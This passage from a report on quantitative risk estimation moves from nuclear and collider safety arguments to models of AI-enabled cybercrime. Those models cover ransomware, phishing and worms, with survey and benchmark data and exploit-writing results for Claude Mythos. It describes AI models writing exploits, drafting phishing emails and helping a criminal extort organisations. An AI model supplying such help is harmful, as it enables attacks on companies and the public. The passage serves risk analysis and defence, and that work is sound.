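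Ten weeks after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Most safety work before 1975 concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Siu and colleagues explain that the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks could matter more to overall risk, and that human error and equipment outside the official safety systems also deserved close attention. The accident therefore supported the study's account of how reactors fail, but it could not show whether the study's probabilities were right, since one accident is compatible with a wide range of rates.

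The nuclear industry began to use probabilistic risk assessment after the accident, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). NASA was slower because an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which discouraged the agency from further quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

### Predictions and the record

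Reactors have now run long enough for analysts to compare some predictions with experience. Raju counted eight commercial reactors whose cores had melted significantly in 15,247 reactor-years through 2012 (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). Siu and colleagues counted one such accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years at US plants of the standard type.

| | Core-damage accidents per million reactor-years |
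|---|---|
| Makers' predictions for three newer designs (Raju) | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Risk assessments of operating US reactors (Siu and colleagues) | 4 to 100, average about 50 |
| US record | about 260 |
| World record | about 520 |

Raju concludes that the makers' figures cannot be right, even if safety has improved rapidly. Siu and colleagues object to applying any worldwide average to a particular plant, because it treats all reactors as interchangeable. The worldwide accident record includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design very different from American reactors, and three of its eight damaged reactors were hit by the same tsunami at Fukushima. The objection is reasonable, since accidents in old reactors cannot directly refute a prediction for a new design. But nothing can confirm the prediction either, because even at the highest of the makers' rates, one accident would be expected only after more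 than a million reactor-years.

The estimates for operating US reactors are easier to defend. At 50 accidents per million reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would be about 17%, so the single accident at Three Mile Island is not very surprising. But the US record supports the estimates only weakly, because it would also fit a rate ten times higher.

There is better evidence for the lower levels of the fault trees. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates analysts had assumed for components generally agreed with later operating data. The same was true of their estimates for four of the five types of safety system that the NRC checked, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. But the frequencies of initiating events that early analysts took from expert judgement were too high.

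The larger danger is that analysts leave something out. The Reactor Safety Study gave only cursory treatment to a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and analysts built detailed models of fires only afterwards. A French study later found that a reactor that is shut down or at low power can, under some conditions, be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power. Published ranges usually don't account for such omissions. For this reason the NRC considers how much a proposed change to a plant would raise or lower the estimate, as well as the total. Many of the errors affect the estimates both before and after the change, so they partly cancel.

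### Safety arguments for particle colliders

Physicists cannot estimate the risk of a collider disaster by testing each part of the event separately, as engineers can with a generator failure. In the late 1990s, physicists preparing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State considered whether it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the planet. Models of strange matter predict widely different properties, so the physicists looked for evidence in nature. High-energy particles from space, called cosmic rays, have struck the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying it.

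*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how this argument developed. A dangerous particle created on the Moon would be moving very fast and might pass straight through, whereas one created in a head-on collision in a machine could move slowly enough to stay. One team therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strange matter these collisions produced would slow down, eventually end up inside newly forming stars, and destroy them. The team used how often astronomers see stars explode to calculate that RHIC had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a disaster.

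This argument needed about 30 steps, and it didn't account for the bias that arises because nobody would survive to record a disaster that killed every observer. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005 and, after correcting for it, found an even lower limit of one in a trillion per year. But by then RHIC had run for five years based on the flawed argument.

Later figures were even smaller. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference.

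### Correcting for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues argue that such a figure is the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Someone deciding whether to switch on the machine needs the probability of disaster overall. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

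P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.000001

This is one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the reported figure were one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers were experts in a hard science who knew that lives were at stake, but they expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

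The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, P(X|not A), is much harder to judge. If it were one in a hundred, the overall chance of disaster in the example would be one in 100,000, but if it were one in a billion, the correction would be negligible. Ord and colleagues admit that there is little basis for choosing a value. The formula cannot give a reliable replacement for the reported figure, but it shows that nobody should take "one in a billion" literally without a separate reason to think disaster would be very unlikely even if the argument failed.

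When a risk estimate is a moderate probability, a flaw in the assessment could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but when the estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower. For example, suppose there is a 1% chance that a reactor's risk assessment is badly wrong, in which case the reactor has accidents at the world's historical rate. An estimate of 50 accidents per million reactor-years would rise to about 55, while the reactor makers' highest prediction, 0.7, would rise to about 6.

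Analysts can shrink the correction by finding a second argument. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano and Steven Giddings similarly combined several arguments when they analyzed the fear that the LHC would create a black hole. They argued first that any such black hole would quickly evaporate. One that did not evaporate would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones that got trapped in matter. Even a stable, neutral black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. But arguments, like generators, can fail together. If the same few specialists check all of them, or if they all rely on the same theory of gravity, multiplying their chances of failure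 repeats General Electric's mistake of treating linked failures as independent.

### What makes these estimates possible

Nuclear engineers agree on what happens when reactor fuel isn't cooled, even though they may disagree about how often a pump fails, so they know which steps to measure. Physicists assessing collider risk agree on much less about strange matter, but they do agree that far more collisions have already happened in nature than any machine will produce. Researchers have no comparable agreement about how people would lose control of AI.

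Both fields can also test parts of the argument without waiting for the disaster. Reactor operators start their generators regularly and learn from near misses, and astronomers can check the ages of stars.

Finally, these fields study things that change slowly enough for old evidence to remain relevant. Ma and colleagues could pool 15 years of records because a generator in 2020 worked much like one in 2006, and the laws of physics do not change at all. AI developers often replace a model within months, so they would need some reason to believe that the new model fails in the same way as the one they tested.

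## Common cybercrime: frequent events and countable attackers

Ordinary cybercrime meets more of the conditions for a defensible estimate than any other risk from frontier AI. Police and insurers deal with many thousands of online frauds and extortion cases a year, and most of the harm is financial. Security specialists also broadly agree on how attacks unfold. Many use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and copying data out. New loss figures are published every year, so analysts can find out fairly quickly if an estimate was badly wrong.

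### What the records leave out

Cybercrime records are less informative than their volume suggests because they are incomplete. In 2024 the FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing, in which criminals send messages that seem to come from someone the victim trusts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a UC Berkeley white paper (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), puts the reported losses at a little over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. Nobody knows how many victims never complained. Companies often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputation, and they cannot report attacks they did not notice. Failed attacks leave the fewest records, and analysts need those records to work out how often attacks succeed.

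Sources also give very different figures for the same crime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) collected statistics on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One source reported that about 57% of small and medium-sized companies had been hit in the past year. If that share held for all of the roughly 360 million such companies in the world, about 200 million would have been victims. Another source counted about 2,500 attacks in the first three months of 2025. A third reported 493 million attempts in 2022, which would average more than 160,000 for each of roughly 3,000 ransomware criminals. Some of these sources probably count every phishing email or automatic scan as an attack.

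The sums of money vary almost as much. Gangs using LockBit, once the most active ransomware service, collected an average of about $53,000 per attack in the United States between 2020 and 2023, but about $5,000 per payment in 2025. One industry survey put the average payment by companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million at $330,000 and the average demand at $109,000. The average payment was about three times the average demand, so the survey may have mixed different kinds of average. Jackson and colleagues add that the industry may overstate some threats in its reports, a major source of baseline figures, to increase demand for security products.

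Evidence of whether criminals used AI is weaker still. An industry group recorded roughly four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, but that period began more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and an email does not show whether a person or an AI wrote it. Some of the best-documented cases come from AI companies that monitor their own users. Anthropic, for example, described a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer would escape this monitoring.

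### Nine models in six steps

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine risk models that apply SaferAI's general method to cyberattacks. They first chose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, target and method of attack. Six of the nine concern common crime: invoice fraud by a lone amateur, extortion with stolen data, the sale of stolen logins, flooding a company's website with traffic, and ransomware against small and large companies. The other three cover sabotage of power utilities and espionage by state hackers.

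In the second step, they split each scenario into the four factors of the basic product (attackers, attempts, probability of success and damage). They then broke the probability of success into ATT&CK tactics, keeping only those whose failure would stop the attack. If *s₁*, *s₂* and so on stand for success at each tactic, the whole attack succeeds with probability

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

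where the bar means "given that". The experts estimated each tactic on the assumption that the previous one had worked. This avoids the mistake in the example of the three payment checks, as long as the experts picture the kind of attacker who would have got that far.

Third, the team estimated the baseline risk, mostly from statistics for the previous two or three years, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each risk model. The baseline assumes an AI that cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task used in the risk models. This assumption does not quite hold for the later statistics, because OpenAI's GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of one of the benchmarks in May 2024. If criminals were using such AI, the baseline already includes some of the uplift.

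In the fourth step, the team chose measurements of AI capability. It considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no reliable ranking by difficulty, so the team had a language model produce one and asked an expert to check part of it.

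In the fifth step, experts linked the benchmarks to the factors by answering questions such as how likely a ransomware group would be to get into the network if it had an AI that could solve every task up to a given one. The answers for increasingly hard tasks give a curve from benchmark score to probability. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For each question, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each person gave 50 sets of estimates. They revised these once, after an online workshop run by superforecasters.

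This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so the human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, the team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer.

The team also had to convert each AI's test results into a position on the curve, because models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the fifteenth would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. The conversion gives each AI a single score but hides which skills the AI has.

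The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run selected one expert and drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. This kept a pessimistic expert's high estimates together, which accounted for one kind of dependency between the factors.

### The numbers for one ransomware scenario

In the human experts' scenario, a gang of about ten professional criminals attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang breaks in through a flaw in software connected to the internet, copies the company's data, locks its files, and demands money to unlock the files and keep the data private. Such gangs are usually "affiliates", which rent ransomware from a larger criminal service and share the ransom with it.

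No register of these gangs exists, so Murray and colleagues estimated their number by starting with all affiliates and removing those that do not fit the scenario. LockBit had about 190 affiliates at its height. The researchers assumed that the three largest services have 150 each and that five others have 50 each, for a total of 700 affiliates.

| | Affiliates remaining |
|---|---|
| All affiliates | 700 |
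| Professional groups of about ten people | 200 |
| Attack companies of this size | 80 |
| Both lock files and steal data | 32 |
| Get in through a software flaw | about 10 |

Every line involves judgement. For the fourth, the team used a source in which about 40% of attacks involved a second form of extortion, while other sources reported data theft in 83% to 96% of cases. If 80% of the gangs used both methods, the scenario would include about 19 gangs instead of 10. The 90% interval runs from 1 to 40.

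The team estimated the number of attempts a gang makes each year in three ways. A gang of ten would have enough working time for about 150. Past records of successful attacks, combined with an assumed success rate of 10%, gave an estimate of 350. The third estimate assumed that a gang needs 12 ransoms a year to stay together. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those successes lead to payment, it has to make 12 / (0.1 × 0.3) = 400 attempts. The team settled on 200, with an interval from 75 to 500.

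Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would make 2,000 attempts a year, of which 200 would succeed and 60 would lead to a ransom. If each ransom is $100,000, the average the gangs are assumed to aim for, the total is roughly $6 million a year. Victims also have to repair their systems whether or not they pay, and the full model includes that cost. The 200 break-ins would be about 2% of all ransomware attacks if the count of 2,500 for early 2025 was typical of the year. The scenario covers such a small part of cybercrime because it has to be specific enough for experts to estimate its details.

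The total is much more uncertain than it looks. The number of attempts a year could range from 75, with both factors at the bottom of their intervals, to 20,000, with both at the top. The average ransom could be $5,000 or $330,000, depending on the source. The inputs are also not independent. If only 5% of attempts succeeded, the second and third ways of estimating attempts would give 700 and 800 instead of 350 and 400. An error in the success rate would therefore partly cancel out in the total, but a simulation that draws the factors separately cannot account for this.

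### What the models found

The team compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that could solve the hardest tasks they had selected from both benchmarks. The October 2025 AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in invoice fraud by amateurs. The hypothetical AI raised it further. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

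Expected damage *fell* in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found another cause in how the language model expressed uncertainty. They calculate the mean of a quantity from its lowest, most likely and highest values as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

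A baseline range of 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10 has a mean of 13.5. If the language model keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the mean drops to 10. If this happened to all four factors, the total would fall by about 70% even though no best guess had changed. The apparent benefit of AI to defenders in these two scenarios may be partly or wholly a result of the narrower ranges.

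The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be because a probability of 60% cannot double, while the number of gangs could grow tenfold. But some of the disagreement was about how crime works. Several experts doubted that better AI would bring in many new gangs, because technical skill is not the main barrier. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old ransomware code without joining a service. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom, a skill neither benchmark tests.

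A few answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without having looked at the baseline, and another gave the same value for every task, regardless of difficulty.

In the one scenario that both the humans and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the increase in total risk was in places less than a tenth of theirs. If its estimates were similarly low in the other eight scenarios, the totals for those scenarios are too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions but suggest that the results may still help with setting priorities. Using them to set priorities also requires care, because a bias that affects quantities more than probabilities could change which scenario or defence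 ranks highest.

The totals also rest on the simplifying assumptions that criminals have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defences stay as they are. The damage figures come from experts' estimates of the average, which poorly capture rare, extreme losses such as those from a worm that spreads by itself.

The benchmark scores used in the risk models are now badly out of date. Cybench scores rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to about 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn. The top BountyBench score was only 12.5%, but its public leaderboard did not yet include the newest models. AI has improved enormously since then, and many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are largely solved. The hypothetical AI that solves every selected task is therefore probably a better guide to how much the best models of late 2026 could help a criminal, but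 the human experts were least certain about that level of capability. The risk curve also ends at that level, so an AI that only just solves the hardest tasks gets the same risk estimate as a far more capable one.

### Estimating the steps or the total

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger questioned whether multiplying the factors is worthwhile. He suspected that experts would give better estimates if someone described a new AI model to them in detail and asked directly how much damage it would cause per year. His main reason was that the multiplication leaves out how people react. If attacks become very profitable, criminals will launch many more. Companies that lose too much money will improve their defences, and the easiest targets will run out. Governments might also step in, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software. An expert asked for the total can take all of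 this into account.

These reactions could greatly change the estimate in the ransomware scenario. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. With everything else fixed, successful break-ins double from 200 to 400. If the profits then attract twice as many gangs, there are 800 break-ins, so the estimate of 400 is too low. But if companies also fix flaws faster and the success rate drops to 5%, there are only 200, even with twice as many gangs, so the estimate is too high.

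SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. An expert asked to estimate total damage has to imagine the whole scenario, and two experts may disagree only because they imagined different ones. The researchers cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting a question into parts improved people's estimates, though they accepted that these may not apply to AI. They also argued that a single total does not show where the risk comes from. A company choosing between faster software updates and better backups needs to know which stage of the attack AI helps with most.

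Roger was not persuaded by the point about agreement. If experts agree on every step but would disagree about the total, they disagree about how the steps combine, and multiplying the estimates hides this by using the organisers' answer. The researchers conceded that fixed behaviour is probably the models' biggest weakness, and that the gains from narrow questions might be lost when the answers are multiplied. They could add links between the factors, for example from profit to the number of attempts, but the experts would then also have to estimate each link's strength. They hope to use both approaches and check the detailed estimates against the direct ones.

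Roger's objection is strong when the purpose is to forecast total losses, because the reactions he lists could easily outweigh AI's effect on any one step, but it is weaker when the purpose is to choose a defence. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on AI-enabled cybercrime, and SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents. AI-enabled cybercrime is one of the few AI risks where such a comparison is practical. Two groups of experts could forecast next year's ransomware losses, one directly and one step by step, to see which came closer.

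### Berkeley's phishing network

Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network for phishing that includes defenders' behaviour. Its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Some of its variables describe the attack, such as how well the AI writes and how believable the message is. Others describe the defence, such as how many messages the email filter catches and how quickly defenders adapt.

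The advantage of a network is that one variable can affect several others. Suppose 40% of phishing emails are convincing. The filter lets through 20% of the convincing ones and 5% of the crude ones, and employees open 50% of the convincing emails that reach them and 10% of the crude ones. Employees then open

(0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.05 × 0.1) = 4.3%

of all the phishing emails sent. Multiplying the average chance of passing the filter (11%) by the average chance that an employee opens an email (26%) would give only 2.9%, because it misses that the same emails fool both the filter and the employee. If AI makes 80% of the emails convincing, the result rises to 8.1%. The network also works backwards. If an employee has opened a phishing email, the chance that it was a convincing one rises from 40% to 93%, which helps investigators judge what went wrong.

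Experiments have already measured some of these values. Jackson and colleagues cite one in which 54% of people clicked on a link in emails that an AI had researched and written, about the same as for emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of phishing emails without flagging any genuine ones. If a filter that good checked every message, and the emails it missed were as convincing as the rest, people would click on fewer than 2% of the AI-written emails sent. A model that included only the attackers' improvement would predict a large rise in successful phishing, while one that also included better filtering might predict a fall.

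The network can also combine expert opinion with data by treating the opinion as a small number of observations. For example, an expert's guess that employees open 10% of emails might count as 2 emails opened out of 20. If a company then records 30 opened out of 100, the combined estimate is 32 out of 120, or about 27%. The guess matters less as more data arrives.

SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones in which a benchmark score affects each factor and the factors do not affect one another. They also come much closer to estimating harm. The Berkeley network is a small illustration without a published set of probabilities, and it stops when the email is opened, before any money is lost. To estimate annual losses, it would need the number of emails sent, the chance that an opened email leads to a theft, and the amount stolen. Jackson and colleagues found no standard way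 to turn an AI's test results into the probabilities that a network needs, so for now that step depends on expert judgement, as it does in SaferAI's models.

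## Rare and very large cyberattacks

Averages from ordinary cybercrime are a poor guide to rare attacks that hit much of an economy at once. A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself between computers without further help from the attacker. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya damaged data on hundreds of thousands of machines, costing roughly $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI report, estimates how much AI could raise the risk of more such attacks. It covers only worms that wipe, lock or corrupt data, and only economic losses.

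WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms of this kind since 2009 to have cost at least $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti derive a base rate of about 13% a year and an average loss on the order of $1 billion a year. But with two events in 17 years, the true rate could be anywhere from one attack every 48 years to one every three.[^3] Even this range assumes that the two attacks were independent. They were not, because both used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had built and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. The two attacks could therefore be counted as a single event.

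Estimates of how often such attacks happen also depend on the period chosen. Halstead and Righetti take a list of 17 major worms since 1998 from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, and 13 of them date from before 2005. Lone hackers released many of the early worms, some of which infected millions of computers. Email filters and automatic updates later made such attacks too difficult for them. The early cases are therefore evidence that lone hackers will release worms like these when they can, but they don't show how often lone hackers can do so now.

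[^3]: This is a 90% confidence interval, assuming a constant rate.

### Capability, willingness and damage

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes. For each class they estimate capability, the chance that a member could launch such a worm within a year, and willingness, the chance that at least one member would do so if able. Multiplying the two gives *pᵢ*, the chance that class *i* attacks that year. The chance of an attack from any of the classes is then

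P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

and multiplying this by the damage gives the expected loss from the first attack. The model stops at the first attack because that attack might lead to better defences or inspire imitators. The authors' own median values, without further progress in AI, give these results:

| Class of attacker | Capability | Willingness | Chance of attack in a year |
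|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists (about 1 million) | about 0% | 99% | about 0% |
| Lone professionals (10,000 to 100,000) | 0.008% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Teams of about ten (100 to 1,000) | 2% | 4% | 0.08% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran (10 to 50) | 33% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Leading states such as the US, China and Russia (about 5) | 95% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these risks come to about 4% a year. Almost all of the risk comes from states, because the people most likely to want an attack are the least able to carry one out. AI could change this by giving the first two classes that ability.

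The formula treats the classes as independent, but the 2017 leak armed Russia and North Korea at the same time. The model also includes the number of attackers in the willingness figure instead of estimating it separately. Suppose AI enabled a quarter of 10,000 lone professionals to build a worm. The model would multiply 25% by the willingness figure of 85% and get 21%. But if 10,000 equally inclined people have an 85% chance of including at least one willing attacker, 2,500 of them have a 38% chance. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

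### One scarce skill

The main barrier in the model is the ability to build what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit". This is code that takes control of computers through a flaw in software on more than 10 million machines, without any user clicking anything. The 2017 leak made such code freely available, and both worms followed within eleven weeks. Since 2009, no worm on that scale has appeared without a leak. Prices also suggest that the ability is rare. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for such an exploit, and the price would fall sharply if tens of thousands of lone hackers could write one.

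But turning an exploit into a worm is also hard. Anyone could download the leaked code, yet only states turned it into worms that did this much damage, and WannaCry was full of errors even though state hackers wrote it. Halstead and Righetti give a lone professional who already has an elite exploit only an 8% chance of building a worm with it within a year. If AI gave a quarter of these hackers an exploit and no other help, the modelled chance of an attack from their class would be 1.7% a year (25% × 8% × 85%). If AI also built the worm, the chance would be 21%. They think an AI that could supply the exploit would probably be good at building the worm too, because both depend on general coding ability.

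Attackers might also get around the bottleneck, since a worm that combined weaker exploits or needed some action from users might still spread widely. The model also leaves out worms that adapt as they spread, which *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated in the laboratory.

### What the survey asked

Halstead and Righetti compared their judgement with other people's in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts answered. In a second wave that December and January, 13 superforecasters answered but only 4 experts, so one answer could shift the experts' median a long way. The experts were people Halstead and Righetti could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. All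 respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the report's estimates. Unlike the experts in SaferAI's ransomware study, they could not discuss their answers with one another.

Respondents considered two situations. In the baseline, AI stops improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to build an elite exploit with three months of full-time work, and anyone can download that AI without safeguards. The first wave gave these probabilities that at least one data-damaging worm would cost $10 billion or more in 2026:

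| | Baseline | With the AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | about 12% | 41% | 3.5-fold |
| Median superforecaster | about 5% | 15% | 3-fold |

Nobody can score these forecasts properly because their conditions were not met. AI kept improving, but it had not reached the survey's threshold by the end of 2025. Even if one of the conditions had been met, a single year would have been weak evidence, because a forecast of 41% still gives a 59% chance of no attack.

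### Baselines that disagree

Halstead and Righetti first estimated the risk without further progress in AI by combining the survey probabilities in the baseline column with an assumed loss of $10 billion to $100 billion. The experts' answers gave an expected loss of $2.4 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $470 million to $12 billion, and the superforecasters' answers gave about $1 billion a year. Both estimates are roughly in line with the historical average.

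The survey also asked about the total damage from all such worms in 2026. Respondents assigned probabilities to bands of damage, the highest from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The survey multiplied each probability by the damage in its band, added the results, and let respondents correct the total. This time the median expert's baseline was about $15 billion and the median superforecaster's about $10 billion.

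Halstead and Righetti find these higher baselines implausible because they are about ten times what the historical record implies. Smaller worms missing from the record could not easily explain the difference. Worms spread exponentially, so a few huge attacks should account for most of the damage.

The historical comparison is weaker than it looks because a 17-year record could easily miss the largest attacks. If a worm that would cause $1 trillion in damage has a 1% chance of striking each year, it adds $10 billion to the expected annual loss, but there is an 84% chance that none would strike in 17 years. Such extreme cases probably explain much of the higher baseline. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage in the top band, which alone adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected loss. The same expert's 20% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion adds at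 most $200 million. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but the difference can change the total by billions of dollars.

A better reason to doubt the figure of $15 billion a year is the likely ceiling on damage, which Halstead and Righetti put at roughly $150 billion for a worm today. If they are right, average losses of $15 billion a year would require a worst-case worm every ten years, or smaller ones more often.

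The step-by-step model also gives very different results depending on whose estimates it uses. Halstead and Righetti's median values give a 4% chance of an attack per year, compared with about 38% using the median experts' values from the second wave and 26% using the superforecasters'. Much of the gap comes from different estimates of whether attackers would be willing to release such a worm. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that at least one leading state would be willing at 3% a year, while the median expert put it at 35%. For teams of about ten, Halstead and Righetti's figure was 4% and the median superforecaster's was 90%.

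Even a record of two attacks is some evidence against the highest of these results. If the chance had been 38% every year since 2009, the probability of seeing two or fewer attacks would have been less than 2%. The experts may have expected conditions to get much worse, or had smaller worms in mind. Multiplying the medians of four people's answers may also have produced a result that none of them believed.

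### Findings that survive

The estimated effect of AI varies much less than the baseline when expressed as a ratio. The median expert's estimate of total damage rose from $15 billion to $67 billion in the AI scenario, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. These increases, of about 4.5-fold and 3.3-fold, are close to those for a $10 billion worm. Errors that affect both scenarios partly cancel, as they do when the NRC compares a nuclear plant before and after a change. But the same people gave both sets of answers after reading the same summary, so the similar ratios are not independent confirmation.

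The size of the increase in dollars is much less certain. The step-by-step model implies that the AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected loss from a first attack. The answers about total damage imply an extra $52 billion for the median expert and $23 billion for the median superforecaster. These results support the claim that widespread access to this skill would add billions of dollars a year to expected losses, but they are not precise enough to show whether a safeguard costing $20 billion a year would be worth the money.

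The authors and the median respondents also agreed that elite exploits are harder to build than the rest of a worm. The median respondents thought that restricting access to the AI and giving selected defenders a four-month head start would each reduce the risk compared with releasing the AI openly. Respondents disagreed widely about how much either policy would help.

### A capability ahead of schedule

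Participants in the first wave also forecast when AI would give a quarter of moderately skilled hackers this ability. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029, according to the report's summary (a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030). Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative because of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic previewed in April 2026.

Earlier that year, Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. In another test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 newly disclosed Windows flaws, finishing the first within 31 minutes of the fix's release.

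These results do not meet the survey's condition. No single exploit had all the features of an elite exploit, and experts with large computing budgets ran the tests. Anthropic also initially limited Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations. But Halstead and Righetti cannot rule out that an open version without safeguards would meet the condition. If it would, the capability arrived three to five years before the median forecasts in the summary.

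The survey avoids part of this error by asking a conditional question. The 41% is the risk if hackers have the skill, whenever that happens. An overall forecast for 2026 would also have required an estimate of the chance that they would have it in time. If that chance were 5%, the median expert's figures would give an overall risk of about 13%, and if it were 50%, about 27%. A forecaster who expected the capability in 2031 would probably have chosen something near the lower figure.

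### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, released fixes for two flaws known as PHP2Shell. Attackers had first tried to exploit them on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Many in the security industry braced for mass attacks.

By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). Japan's banks still went offline. The next day, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that criminals who control networks of hijacked devices had joined the attacks, still without a confirmed success.

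SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that there was still no widespread exploitation on 26 October. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but only on a decoy set up to be easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that an attack on a European government agency was related to the flaws.

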